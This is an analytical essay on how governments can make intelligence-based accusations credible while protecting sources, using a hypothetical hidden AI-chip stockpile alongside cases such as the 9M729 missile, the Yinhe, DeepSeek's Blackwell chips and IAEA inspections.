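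British forces did much the same in the Second World War. When they learned from decrypted messages where an enemy convoy would be, they often sent an aircraft to find it and made sure the convoy's crews saw the aircraft before the attack. They wanted the enemy to believe that the aircraft had discovered the convoy, an explanation that included a real flight but left out the decrypted messages.

### The releases before Russia invaded Ukraine

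The American and British releases of 2021 and 2022 are the largest recent test of these techniques. According to Calabresi's account in TIME, the first sanitized version was for Vladimir Putin. The White House had part of a secret briefing on Russia's plans downgraded (cleared for less restricted use) so that the CIA director, William Burns, could confront Putin without exposing sources. Burns did so by telephone from Moscow in early November 2021. On the way home, the American team gave NATO and EU partners a more detailed presentation, but several remained sceptical.

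Officials then prepared a public version. They found commercial satellite photographs of the troop build-ups they had already seen in secret imagery, and combined these with news reports and some details from the briefing. They agreed the text with the intelligence agencies and gave it to the *Washington Post*, which published its story on 3 December.

The photographs could replace only part of the secret evidence. They showed troops near the border, and Dylan and Maguire point out in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* that the signs there were hardly ambiguous and included field hospitals. But the photographs could not show that Russia intended to attack.

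National Security Council staff usually sent requests to an ODNI office of fewer than ten people, which agreed the wording with the agencies that had collected the intelligence. The White House learned to ask for single facts, maps or graphics instead of whole reports. Intelligence officers were reluctant at first, but TIME reports that the people running secret programmes came to accept the process once they saw how officials used the sanitized material.

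Britain published some of its own intelligence. On 22 January 2022 the Foreign Office said that Russia was considering a former Ukrainian member of parliament to lead a puppet government in Kyiv. It gave no evidence. The politician denied the claim and said Russia had banned him from entering. On 17 February the Ministry of Defence published a map of possible invasion routes. Britain has said much less about how it cleared these releases than the United States has about its own.

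Both governments withheld how they knew what Russia intended. Former American intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted the United States could read Putin's own communications, and thought it more likely that the agencies had intercepted messages between other people in the Russian government and military. Orders for an invasion have to reach more people as the date approaches, and those people tell others, so by February a statement about the plan could have come from any of many people. State B's purchase was much smaller, and no more than a few hundred people may ever know about it.

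Nobody has publicly traced the loss of a source to these releases, but as with the tracker reports, that is only weak evidence that no source was lost. The guesses in The Intercept suggest how much an outsider could work out from the sanitized text alone. Russian counterintelligence officers could also draw on their own records of who had received which orders.

### How sanitizing fails

Two releases that are harmless separately can identify a source when combined. Suppose State A's foreign ministry says in January that it has known about the chips since April, before the first tracked shipment arrived. In March its trade ministry imposes sanctions on the distributor. The information behind the January statement could have come from anyone who knew about the purchase, and the sanctions could be based on customs records. Neither release mentions an informant, but together they suggest that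 somebody at the distributor was passing information to State A by April. If only 12 of the distributor's 400 employees knew about the order that early, State B can narrow its search to them.

This becomes harder to prevent as releases multiply. ODNI used to receive one or two requests a month to downgrade intelligence, but Lawfare reports that they now arrive daily. Eighteen releases a year form 153 pairs (18 × 17/2), while 365 form 66,430. No official can compare them all from memory, so State A needs a searchable record of all its releases, its allies' statements and anything the public can look up.

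Outsiders can use public information to identify the source of a released image. In 2019 President Trump tweeted a sharp photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site, reportedly taken by a secret KH-11 satellite. A black box in one corner appeared to hide the photograph's markings. Amateur satellite watchers soon identified the satellite by using the shadows and viewing angle to work out when and from where the camera took the picture, then matching this with orbits they had already calculated.

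Agencies can also take this worry too far. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of universities where it had secretly funded research, because an informed reader might work out which researchers had taken part. That was reasonable, but almost any detail could help identify a source if combined with the right other fact. When an agency objects to a detail on these grounds, State A's officials should ask which other fact would complete the identification and whether State B is likely to have it. The objection is much weaker if the agency can't suggest one.

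A false cover story can be exposed. When the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, the United States said that a weather research aircraft had strayed off course. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then revealed that the pilot was alive and had been spying, and a summit in Paris collapsed soon afterwards. If State A accused State B of hiding chips and claimed that satellites had counted them, any competent analyst could explain that satellites can't count chips through a roof. State B would then use the lie to discredit the true part of the accusation. A false story that pointed to a warehouse clerk could be even worse, since the clerk might go to prison for it. State A can instead refuse to discuss its sources, which gives State B no cover story to disprove.

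Editors can also remove so much detail to protect a source that nobody can test the claim. On 3 February 2022 American officials said that Russia was preparing a film of a staged attack as a pretext for invading. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked State Department spokesman Ned Price for evidence, Price repeated the allegation. War on the Rocks pointed out that if no film appeared, the intelligence might have been wrong, or Russia might have changed its plans because of the announcement. The Reagan administration had a similar problem in the 1980s with aerial photographs of Soviet military sites in Latin America. It did not explain where or how it had taken them, and Democrats accused it of choosing them for political purposes, according to Good Authority.

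Before deleting the details that identify its source, State A should mark the details that outsiders could check. Sometimes these are the same details, such as serial numbers copied from the distributor's packing list.

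## Whether others believe a claim whose evidence is withheld

State A may end up saying that State B has at least 25,000 undeclared chips but refusing to explain how it knows, so nobody outside State A can check the claim. It would say this if the sales manager was right, but also if the manager had misread the orders or invented them for money. It might even say it without believing it, to have an excuse for leaving the treaty.

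### How far an accusation should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. An observer starts with the odds that State B has the chips, then multiplies them by how much likelier the accusation is if the chips exist than if they don't:

new odds = old odds × P(accusation if chips exist) / P(accusation if no chips exist)

Suppose an outside government thinks there is a 20% chance that State B is hiding chips, or odds of 1 to 4. It expects State A to accuse State B 60% of the time if the chips exist and 30% of the time if they don't. An accusation is twice as likely if the chips exist, so it doubles the odds to 1 to 2 and raises the government's estimate to 33%. If the government thinks State A would accuse State B whether or not the chips exist, the accusation leaves its estimate at 20%.

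The government becomes more likely to believe an accusation when it sees something that would be surprising if the accusation were false. Repeating the accusation more firmly doesn't help, because a mistaken accuser can do that too. The chances in this table are invented, and each row starts from 33%.

| What the outside government sees next | Chance if State B has the chips | Chance if it doesn't | New belief |
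|---|---|---|---|
| State B denies everything | 95% | 100% | 32% |
| An ally repeats State A's report | 40% | 40% | 33% |
| Commercial images show a new substation and cooling plant at the address State A named | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| A second government confirms the chips from its own sources | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| Lorries empty the building within a week of the announcement | 50% | 2% | 93% |

The images and the second government's confirmation would together raise belief to 92%, but only if they are independent. If the second government's source is the same sales manager, its confirmation adds nothing. Outsiders often can't tell whether the source is the same, because both governments are hiding their sources.

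### Raising belief without showing the source

Naming a site makes State A's claim more believable mainly because the claim could then be proved wrong. A prompt search that found a cold store at 12 Canal Street would disprove a claim that the chips were there, but no number of empty buildings would disprove a claim that they were somewhere in State B.

A prediction works in the same way if it is specific and unlikely to come true by chance. State B may try to make it fail. If State A predicts that lorries will come, State B can keep them away, but then the chips are still there for inspectors to find. A failed prediction also weakens State A's case, because if no lorries come, the outside government's belief falls from 33% back to its starting point of about 20%.

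Some predictions, such as what cover story State B's officials will give for the building, are useful only if State B doesn't know about them. State A can add a long random number to the text of its prediction, so that nobody can guess the text, and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from both. When it later reveals both, anyone can check that they match the code. But State A could publish 50 codes and reveal only the prediction that came true, so observers should ask how many it published.

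Independent instruments help most when they measure what is in dispute. The satellite pictures released before the invasion of Ukraine, for instance, could not show what Russia intended. Even a recording may not settle a dispute. In 2019 the US military released a video that appeared to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine from a damaged tanker. Carnegie and Carson wrote in Good Authority that even allies questioned it, because the images were ambiguous and no other evidence supported the American interpretation.

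Whether others believe an accusation also depends on the accuser's record. If inspectors have checked ten of State A's accusations and confirmed nine, a simple estimate of the chance that its next accusation is right is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 83%. One more failure would lower this to 77%. Accusations that nobody could check shouldn't count either way. Audiences are probably less forgiving than this estimate, since they remember a famous failure, such as the American claims about Iraq in 2003, far better than a dozen quiet successes.

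Finally, State A can make a false accusation expensive for itself. Suppose it gains G if an inspection proves it right and loses L if it is wrong. If it believes the claim with probability p, accusing State B is worthwhile only when

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L).

If State A had nothing to lose from a wrong accusation, it might accuse State B on a 5% suspicion. If a wrong accusation would hurt it three times as much as a correct one would help, it would need to be at least 75% sure. State A could expose itself to such a loss by promising that, if the search finds nothing, State B may inspect any building in State A. This would show that State A is sincere, but its informant could still be unreliable.

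### DeepSeek's Blackwell chips

The closest case involving chips is a December 2025 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, which cited unnamed sources who said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using banned Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips were first installed in data centres in countries that permitted their sale, and after they passed inspection, the installations were dismantled and the chips shipped to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation and received no tips, and called the scheme "farfetched" (*DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*).

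On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official made much the same allegation, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips.

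The replies did little to help outsiders judge the claim. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department didn't respond. The Chinese embassy objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", according to the text in Arab News, but its quoted statement did not address whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia.

By the tests above, this claim was fairly weak. Inner Mongolia is larger than France and Germany combined, so naming it barely narrows a search. The official was anonymous and had little to lose by being wrong. Washington was also arguing about whether to let Chinese companies buy the less powerful H200, and people on both sides could use the story to support their case. One former White House official treated the allegation as settled, telling Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed why H200 approvals would be a "lifeline" for Chinese developers.

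The official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal the American chips, and that it would publicly claim to have trained the model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Reuters report in Virginia Business. The second prediction was a poor test of whether DeepSeek had used American chips, because it had reasons to praise Huawei either way. It had already withheld the model from American chipmakers before release, and an analyst quoted in The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* thought this was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage.

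On 24 April, DeepSeek released a preview of the model, V4, which it presented as adapted to Huawei chips (Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026)). The prediction proved half true. Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of Flash, the smaller version, but DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips (The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*). DeepSeek's technical report did mention Nvidia, saying that the company had verified one of its techniques on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware (eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026)).

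Much better evidence came in November from the model itself. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Before training, software fills the weights with pseudo-random values, whose arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of those first values survive training. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue recovered the traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting seed and layout for ones that reproduced them.

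V4-Flash matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and the larger V4-Pro matched one with 152. DeepSeek's previous generation had matched Hopper, Nvidia's older design. With that many combinations, the best accidental match should reach about 8 standard deviations, while the best matches for the six Chinese models that DePue linked to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and DePue reproduced the V4-Flash match on real Blackwell chips.

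This strongly supports the part of the allegation about Blackwell. It is not quite proof, because DeepSeek could in principle have created the starting values on one kind of chip and trained the model on another. If DeepSeek tried to remove technical indicators, it did not remove this one.

The claim about Inner Mongolia still rests on the official's word, and location matters most for deciding whether anyone broke the law. Chinese companies may generally rent Nvidia chips abroad, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China (Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). A White House adviser said that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). American officials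 also feared that Chinese companies had bought Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). Training on chips obtained by any of these routes could leave the same traces in the weights.

Ordinary documents can sometimes show where chips are. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes them. A fingerprint and a filing are useful together because they come from independent sources and neither exposes an informant. Nothing comparable has become public for DeepSeek.

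Later news made smuggling in general more believable. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one rack of the chips to the manufacturer Gigabyte. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His statement contrasts sharply with the earlier "farfetched", but neither report places DeepSeek's chips in Inner Mongolia.

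Some reports that appeared to confirm the February claim only repeated it. Several newspapers carried the claim, all from the same Reuters interview. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* judged that DeepSeek still appeared "extraordinarily dependent" on American technology, but the evidence it lists begins with US government officials, so it might not be an independent second source.

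Denials can rest on withheld evidence too. Grunewald reports that when Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, but did not say how many it had found there. Outsiders cannot check this claim, just as they cannot check the official's claim about Inner Mongolia.

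The allegation had no obvious effect on policy. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to a company. The panel may not have been acting on the chip claim, since DeepSeek faced other accusations, including that it had copied the capabilities of American models. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, so disbelief did not stop the listing.

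DePue's method may not work for long now that it is public, because a developer could create a model's starting values on an older chip and then train it on Blackwells. The method also needs published weights, which State B would be unlikely to release for a secret model. DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, so State B could train a similar model on about a sixteenth of its 40,000 hidden chips.

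### The 9M729 missile

The United States had more success persuading its allies that Russia had broken the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but it took more than five years. The 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American officials believed Russia had tested a cruise missile in that range, and they released what they knew a little at a time.

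| Date | What the United States disclosed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | A private complaint to Russia | Russia said it had looked into the matter and considered it closed |
| January 2014 | A briefing for NATO allies | Allies took no public position on the charge |
| July 2014 | A public finding that Russia had broken the treaty, without the missile's name | Russia denied it, said it had seen no proof and accused the United States of violations |
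| April 2017 | A list of what it had told Russia privately, including test coordinates and company names | Russia still said that the charge lacked specifics |
| Late 2017 | The missile's Russian name, 9M729 | Russia acknowledged the missile but denied that its range was illegal; NATO expressed serious concerns |
| 30 November 2018 | An account of how Russia had disguised the tests | NATO foreign ministers endorsed the charge four days later |

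Until the Americans named the missile, Russia could say it didn't know which one they meant. Afterwards the two sides argued about one number, the missile's range.

Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, gave the November 2018 briefing. The treaty let a country test a missile to more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each series looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

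Coats did not explain how American agencies had measured the flights or recognised the missile in both series. The briefing probably did little harm to American intelligence gathering, since Russia had known for at least a year and a half that the Americans had the test coordinates. Coats gave outsiders an explanation that fitted both the American charge and Russia's insistence that its mobile tests had been short.

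European governments had asked for more evidence, and after President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, they also wanted time for a last attempt to save it. In July 2018 NATO allies had called a violation the "most plausible assessment" in the absence of a credible Russian answer. By 4 December they had "concluded" that the missile broke the treaty, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply.

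The briefing alone doesn't explain why the allies agreed, because they had been receiving secret briefings for years and had a strong interest in looking united. The Dutch government's position is better evidence, because it did more than repeat the American case. It told its parliament in late November 2018 that it could confirm the missile from its own intelligence.

Russia responded in January 2019 by showing foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow, and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. The United States and several allies stayed away. A viewer can't tell how far a missile flies by looking at its closed canister, or what chips have computed by looking at a photograph of their data hall. Russia kept the missile, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

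Stronger public evidence came from the war in Ukraine, more than six years after the treaty ended. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukrainian targets. Ukrainian officials told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, and Reuters examined pictures of debris marked with the missile's name. If that distance is right, the American charge was correct and Russia's figure of 480 kilometres was false.

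### The *Yinhe*

In July 1993 the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both chemicals can be used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride can also be used to make nerve agents, but both have ordinary industrial uses. China investigated and said that neither was on board.

American ships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, which waited for weeks near the Persian Gulf because it could not get permission to dock. China finally agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Chinese and Saudi officials carried out the search with American technical advisers. On 4 September, about six weeks after the first complaint, the three sides stated in a signed report that neither chemical was in the cargo.

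The intelligence was wrong, even though the United States had named the ship, the chemicals and the destination, and had staked its reputation on the accusation. American officials said that they had acted in good faith on several sources. This suggests that the sources were less independent than they had seemed, or that they had all picked up a shipment that was planned but never loaded. The United States refused to apologise or pay compensation, so China bore much of the cost of the mistake.

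Chinese diplomats still brought up the *Yinhe* decades later when they wanted to dismiss American intelligence. They could use it to reject a new accusation without addressing the facts, and American officials had to overcome that objection when they asked Beijing to stop other suspicious shipments. It is harder to say how much the incident changed Chinese behaviour, because a government that doesn't want to stop a shipment will find some reason not to. The United States kept making such accusations, and in 1997 it imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals for supplying Iran's chemical weapons programme, which did not require China to believe the evidence.

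If State A sends inspectors to Canal Street and they find a cold store, it should admit the mistake quickly and pay for the disruption. Otherwise State B will still be using the mistake to cast doubt on State A's claims when State A finds the building that holds the chips.

### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled its tests through decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. At first the United States published no data to support these claims.

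It had made a similar claim about Russia in 2019 without releasing evidence, and Russia called that a "crude provocation", according to Good Authority. The new claim was easier to check because it gave a date. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of instruments that detect explosions. Its head, Robert Floyd, responded on the day the claim was made that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the alleged time.

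Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from Lop Nur, China's old test site, about 720 kilometres away. He said there was very little chance it was anything but a single explosion, and ruled out an earthquake or mining.

The CTBTO then confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. It said that its network could reliably detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent or more, and that these events were far below that level. It could not confidently determine their cause from this data alone.

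A rough calculation shows why the reading settles so little. One standard formula for explosions in hard rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotonnes).

If the event was an explosion, a magnitude of 2.75 implies a yield of about 5 tonnes. But setting off an explosion in a large enough cavity, known as decoupling, can weaken the signal by a factor of around 70, so the same reading could come from an explosion of about 380 tonnes. Magnitude alone isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart, and the United States accused China of using decoupling.

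China called the allegation unfounded and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume its own nuclear testing. That motive was at least plausible, since Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. An outside observer should therefore give the accusation alone less weight, but the seismic signal is still evidence whatever the motive. Inspectors could look for radioactive traces at Lop Nur, but the treaty that would allow such inspections isn't in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

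### Comparing the four claims

| Claim | What the United States showed | Who could check it | What resulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yinhe*, 1993 | The ship, the chemicals and the destination | Chinese and Saudi inspectors, with American advisers | The search disproved the claim in about six weeks |
| 9M729, 2013–2018 | Eventually, the missile's name and the pattern of its tests | Allies with their own intelligence | NATO accepted the claim, but Russia kept the missile |
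| DeepSeek, February 2026 | The type of chip, a region and two predictions | Anyone able to analyse the published weights, for the chip type only | Independent work supported the chip type but not the location |
| Nuclear test, February 2026 | A date, then a site and a seismic reading | The CTBTO and independent seismologists | The CTBTO confirmed a signal but not its cause |

All four accusations came from one country, and they are well known partly because they went badly or dragged on, so they aren't evidence of how often such claims succeed. They suggest that the amount of detail matters less than whether somebody can test the part in dispute. The seismic reading was precise to two decimal places but left the main question open, while the search of the *Yinhe* answered the question completely.

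State A's Eastport statement has the same weakness as the nuclear-test claim. State B will readily admit that it built a substation, and only someone allowed inside the building can confirm what it contains.

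## Passing evidence to international inspectors

State A could privately give the address to inspectors who have a right to enter the building. They would go to Canal Street, count the chips and announce what they saw. Other governments would then rely on the inspectors' word instead of State A's, and nobody would have to mention the sales manager.

In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) argues that intelligence agencies and inspectors need each other. The agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating, but international inspectors are given access because states regard them as legitimate. No inspectorate exists for AI chips, so the evidence on how intelligence sharing with inspectors works comes from the IAEA and from two UN commissions that searched Iraq for banned weapons.

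### An inspectorate that can keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* gives the fullest theory of passing evidence to international inspectors. It defines an incrimination benefit as what a state gains by exposing a rival's violation, and an adaptation cost as what the state loses when others adapt to the disclosure. It argues that a state facing both usually stays silent.

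An inspectorate that keeps secrets can persuade a state to share evidence it would otherwise withhold. Suppose State A would gain 5 from a public accusation and lose 10 if State B found its source, the sales manager. If publication has an 80% chance of exposing the manager, the expected loss is 8, so State A says nothing. Telling inspectors might gain it only 4, since they could be slow or decide not to act. But if this cuts the chance of exposure to 20%, the expected loss falls to 2, and State A should tell them.

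The inspectorate would keep the intelligence secret, have its own experts check it and publish its conclusions without the sensitive details. Carnegie and Carson compare this arrangement to a bank vault. Most earlier scholars had seen international organisations as useful because they pass information to everybody.

Telling only a few trusted allies is safer still, but it may not achieve much, because the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its nuclear obligations. Carnegie and Carson point out that the United States might trust only Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

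War crimes prosecutors had the same problem in the 1990s. Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, which alerted Serbian leaders and allowed them to scatter the evidence. The UN tribunal for Yugoslavia later adopted rules to protect confidential material. The United States then gave the tribunal intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

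In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the theory on the IAEA. They collected data on the intelligence states had given the agency and examined every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The first finding is easier to accept than the second. The agency improved its handling of secrets in the 1990s, but any of three other changes could have reduced the number of suspected facilities: the Cold War had ended, the Board had told inspectors to look for undeclared material, and inspectors had begun to take environmental samples. According to the record of their replication data, Carnegie and Carson drew on published IAEA documents and declassified American files, among other archives, so their data on sharing could easily have missed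 a tip that both sides kept secret.

The interviews suggest that leaks from international organisations are rare, though the interviewees had an interest in saying so. One interviewee admitted that an organisation's members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members still found those systems useful because they kept everyone else out. State A would find this less reassuring if State B were one of those few states.

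Carnegie and Carson also raise two objections to their own solution. A powerful state can influence whom the inspectors investigate by choosing which intelligence to share, and it has little reason to report its friends. If an ally of State A has also hidden 40,000 chips, the inspectors may hear only about State B. The treaty would then be enforced against only one side, even if every tip were true. Money may add to this influence. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan (2026) that the United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget.

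The other objection is that secrecy conflicts with open procedure, because governments may have to vote on conclusions without seeing all the evidence. Maslov and Ustinov, two Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, complain in *IAEA Verification Activities* (2020) that intelligence and other outside information have been the basis for almost all the IAEA Board's findings against states. This is exaggerated, since Romania's new government itself reported its predecessor's violation in 1992, and the agency's own samples raised the first doubts about North Korea. The complaint is fairer for Syria and Iran.

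### How the IAEA handles a tip

Hans Blix, who then ran the IAEA, asked its Board in December 1991 to let the agency use intelligence from member states. Iraq had just shown how much inspectors could miss without it. He proposed that two specialists reporting directly to him receive the material and advise him on whether to use it. Western governments agreed, but many developing countries objected that the agency would start to work like Interpol, acting on information from national intelligence services.

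In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors confirmed that inspectors should check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. According to Maslov and Ustinov, the Board never decided whether to call on member states to share what they knew. The agency used information from members anyway, but didn't describe its procedure until 2014, after Russia had begun to criticise "intelligence-driven" inspections.

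IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) sets out the procedure. Tips make up a very small part of what the agency receives. States send it about 700,000 entries a year in their nuclear accounts, and around 150 reports of nuclear-related purchases that a supplier refused. When a tip arrives, staff go through roughly these steps:

1. Specialists judge whether the source is credible, whether the technical details make sense and whether the subject is any business of the agency.
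2. They register the tip and store it on a network separate from the rest of the agency's. Only staff who need it for their work may see it, and the system logs what they do. Classified papers go into safes in secure offices.
3. A team responsible for the country compares the tip with the state's declarations, inspection results, trade data and satellite images. In 2014 the agency was buying images from about 20 commercial providers.
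4. If the tip still raises doubts, the agency asks the accused state about it. It may send a letter, carry out an inspection or request access to a new place.
5. Senior staff and an internal committee review the team's report, and the Director General tells the Board what the agency has concluded.

The agency says that some tips have proved accurate and others have lacked credibility, but it doesn't say how many of each. It has a strong interest in sounding careful, though its record gives some evidence that it is. In 2003 it concluded that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and it did so partly by comparing the names and titles in them with public information.

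Tips from governments often reach the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in poor condition. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) reports that a government may degrade a photograph before handing it over, to hide how sharp the original was, which makes it harder to authenticate. In practice, the government that supplies a tip also decides what the accused country may see. Rauf says that some states have told the IAEA to investigate a country without showing that country the information or revealing who supplied it. He thinks the agency can use intelligence to ask questions but needs further evidence before it does more.

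A leak can damage the inspectorate even if its own staff weren't responsible. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph that appeared to show Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion. The AP said officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme had supplied the graph. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably seen it already and was still debating whether it was genuine. Iran used the episode to argue that Western countries wanted the agency to spy on weaker ones.

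Even if inspectors keep intelligence secret, it may be of little use unless they can enter the sites it identifies. Several states had been telling the International Atomic Energy Agency about possible secret nuclear work in Iran since the early 1990s, according to Carnegie Endowment (2012), but inspectors still needed Iran's permission to enter the suspected sites.

### North Korea, 1992–93

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples from equipment and waste at its nuclear complex in Yongbyon. Separation removes americium from plutonium, and more americium then builds up as some of the plutonium decays, so chemists can use the amount present to estimate when the plutonium was last separated. The samples pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991. North Korea had evidently produced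 more plutonium than it had declared, but the samples couldn't show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

American satellite photographs taken over several years suggested where to look for the answer. They appeared to show workers building a two-storey waste store and then burying the lower storey. Inspectors who visited in September 1992 had seen only the upper one. At an older waste site, workers had apparently added soil and trees.

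The United States shared these photographs with the agency and, in February 1993, let Blix show them to the Board in a closed session. This was a concession, since anyone in the room could see how good the pictures were. But the United States did not publish them, so other governments and the public had to rely on accounts of the meeting.

The Board was convinced and gave North Korea a month to open both sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and the agency was acting on intelligence from a hostile country. On 12 March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council on 1 April, but inspectors never got into the buried storey.

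The agency was in a strong position because its case began with its own samples. North Korea could dismiss the photographs as American propaganda, but it could not say the same of waste it had handed over. State A's inspectors would be in a similar position if their own count at a declared data centre had failed to match State B's records before they heard about Canal Street.

### The Iranian weapons-study documents

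In 2005 the United States began showing the IAEA files that seemed to come from a secret Iranian weapons programme. The files described work on a uranium compound called green salt, high-explosive tests, and the redesign of a missile's nose to carry what might have been a nuclear warhead.

The agency could question Iran about the files but couldn't give it copies of many of them. ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, explained in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to pass copies on. In another statement to the Board, he publicly called on the governments that had supplied the files to let Iran have them.

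Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page presentation that called the documents forgeries and pointed to flaws in their form and format. Iran complained that it couldn't prove they were forged without copies. It also admitted that some of the information was true.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes how the agency tried to work around the problem. It asked Iran to mark which parts of the documents were correct and which were false. It also asked for the originals of letters and contracts that Iran agreed were real, for interviews with people named in the documents, and for visits to three workshops. It offered to work out how Iran could protect its conventional missile secrets while answering. Iran had not provided any of this by September 2008.

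Iran's complaint about not having copies was partly fair. An expert can't test a document's paper and ink, or check a computer file's history, by looking at it on somebody else's screen. But Iran didn't need a copy to say whether a named engineer existed or what a workshop had made. The agency's requests depended on evidence already in Iran, so they would have been just as useful if every American file had been false.

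The inquiry lasted another seven years. In 2011 the agency reported that more than ten states had supplied information and that it found the information credible overall. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that some work had continued until 2009, but that none of it had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. These findings supported the general account in the files but did not establish that every page was authentic.

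### Syria, 2007–08

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. Months earlier, the United States had seen Israeli evidence that the building was a nuclear reactor, but it did not brief the IAEA until 24 April 2008. American officials then released photographs that appeared to show the reactor's interior during construction, without explaining who had taken them.

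They said they had waited because publicity might have forced Syria to retaliate. That could explain their silence after the raid, though they might still have told the IAEA in confidence. Israel had an obvious reason not to involve the agency before the raid, because it would probably have asked Syria about the building. ElBaradei criticised Israel for bombing first and both countries for withholding the information.

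By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building. They still found particles of processed uranium. Syria suggested the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency considered unlikely. Syria refused a second visit and denied access to three other sites that might have been connected to the first.

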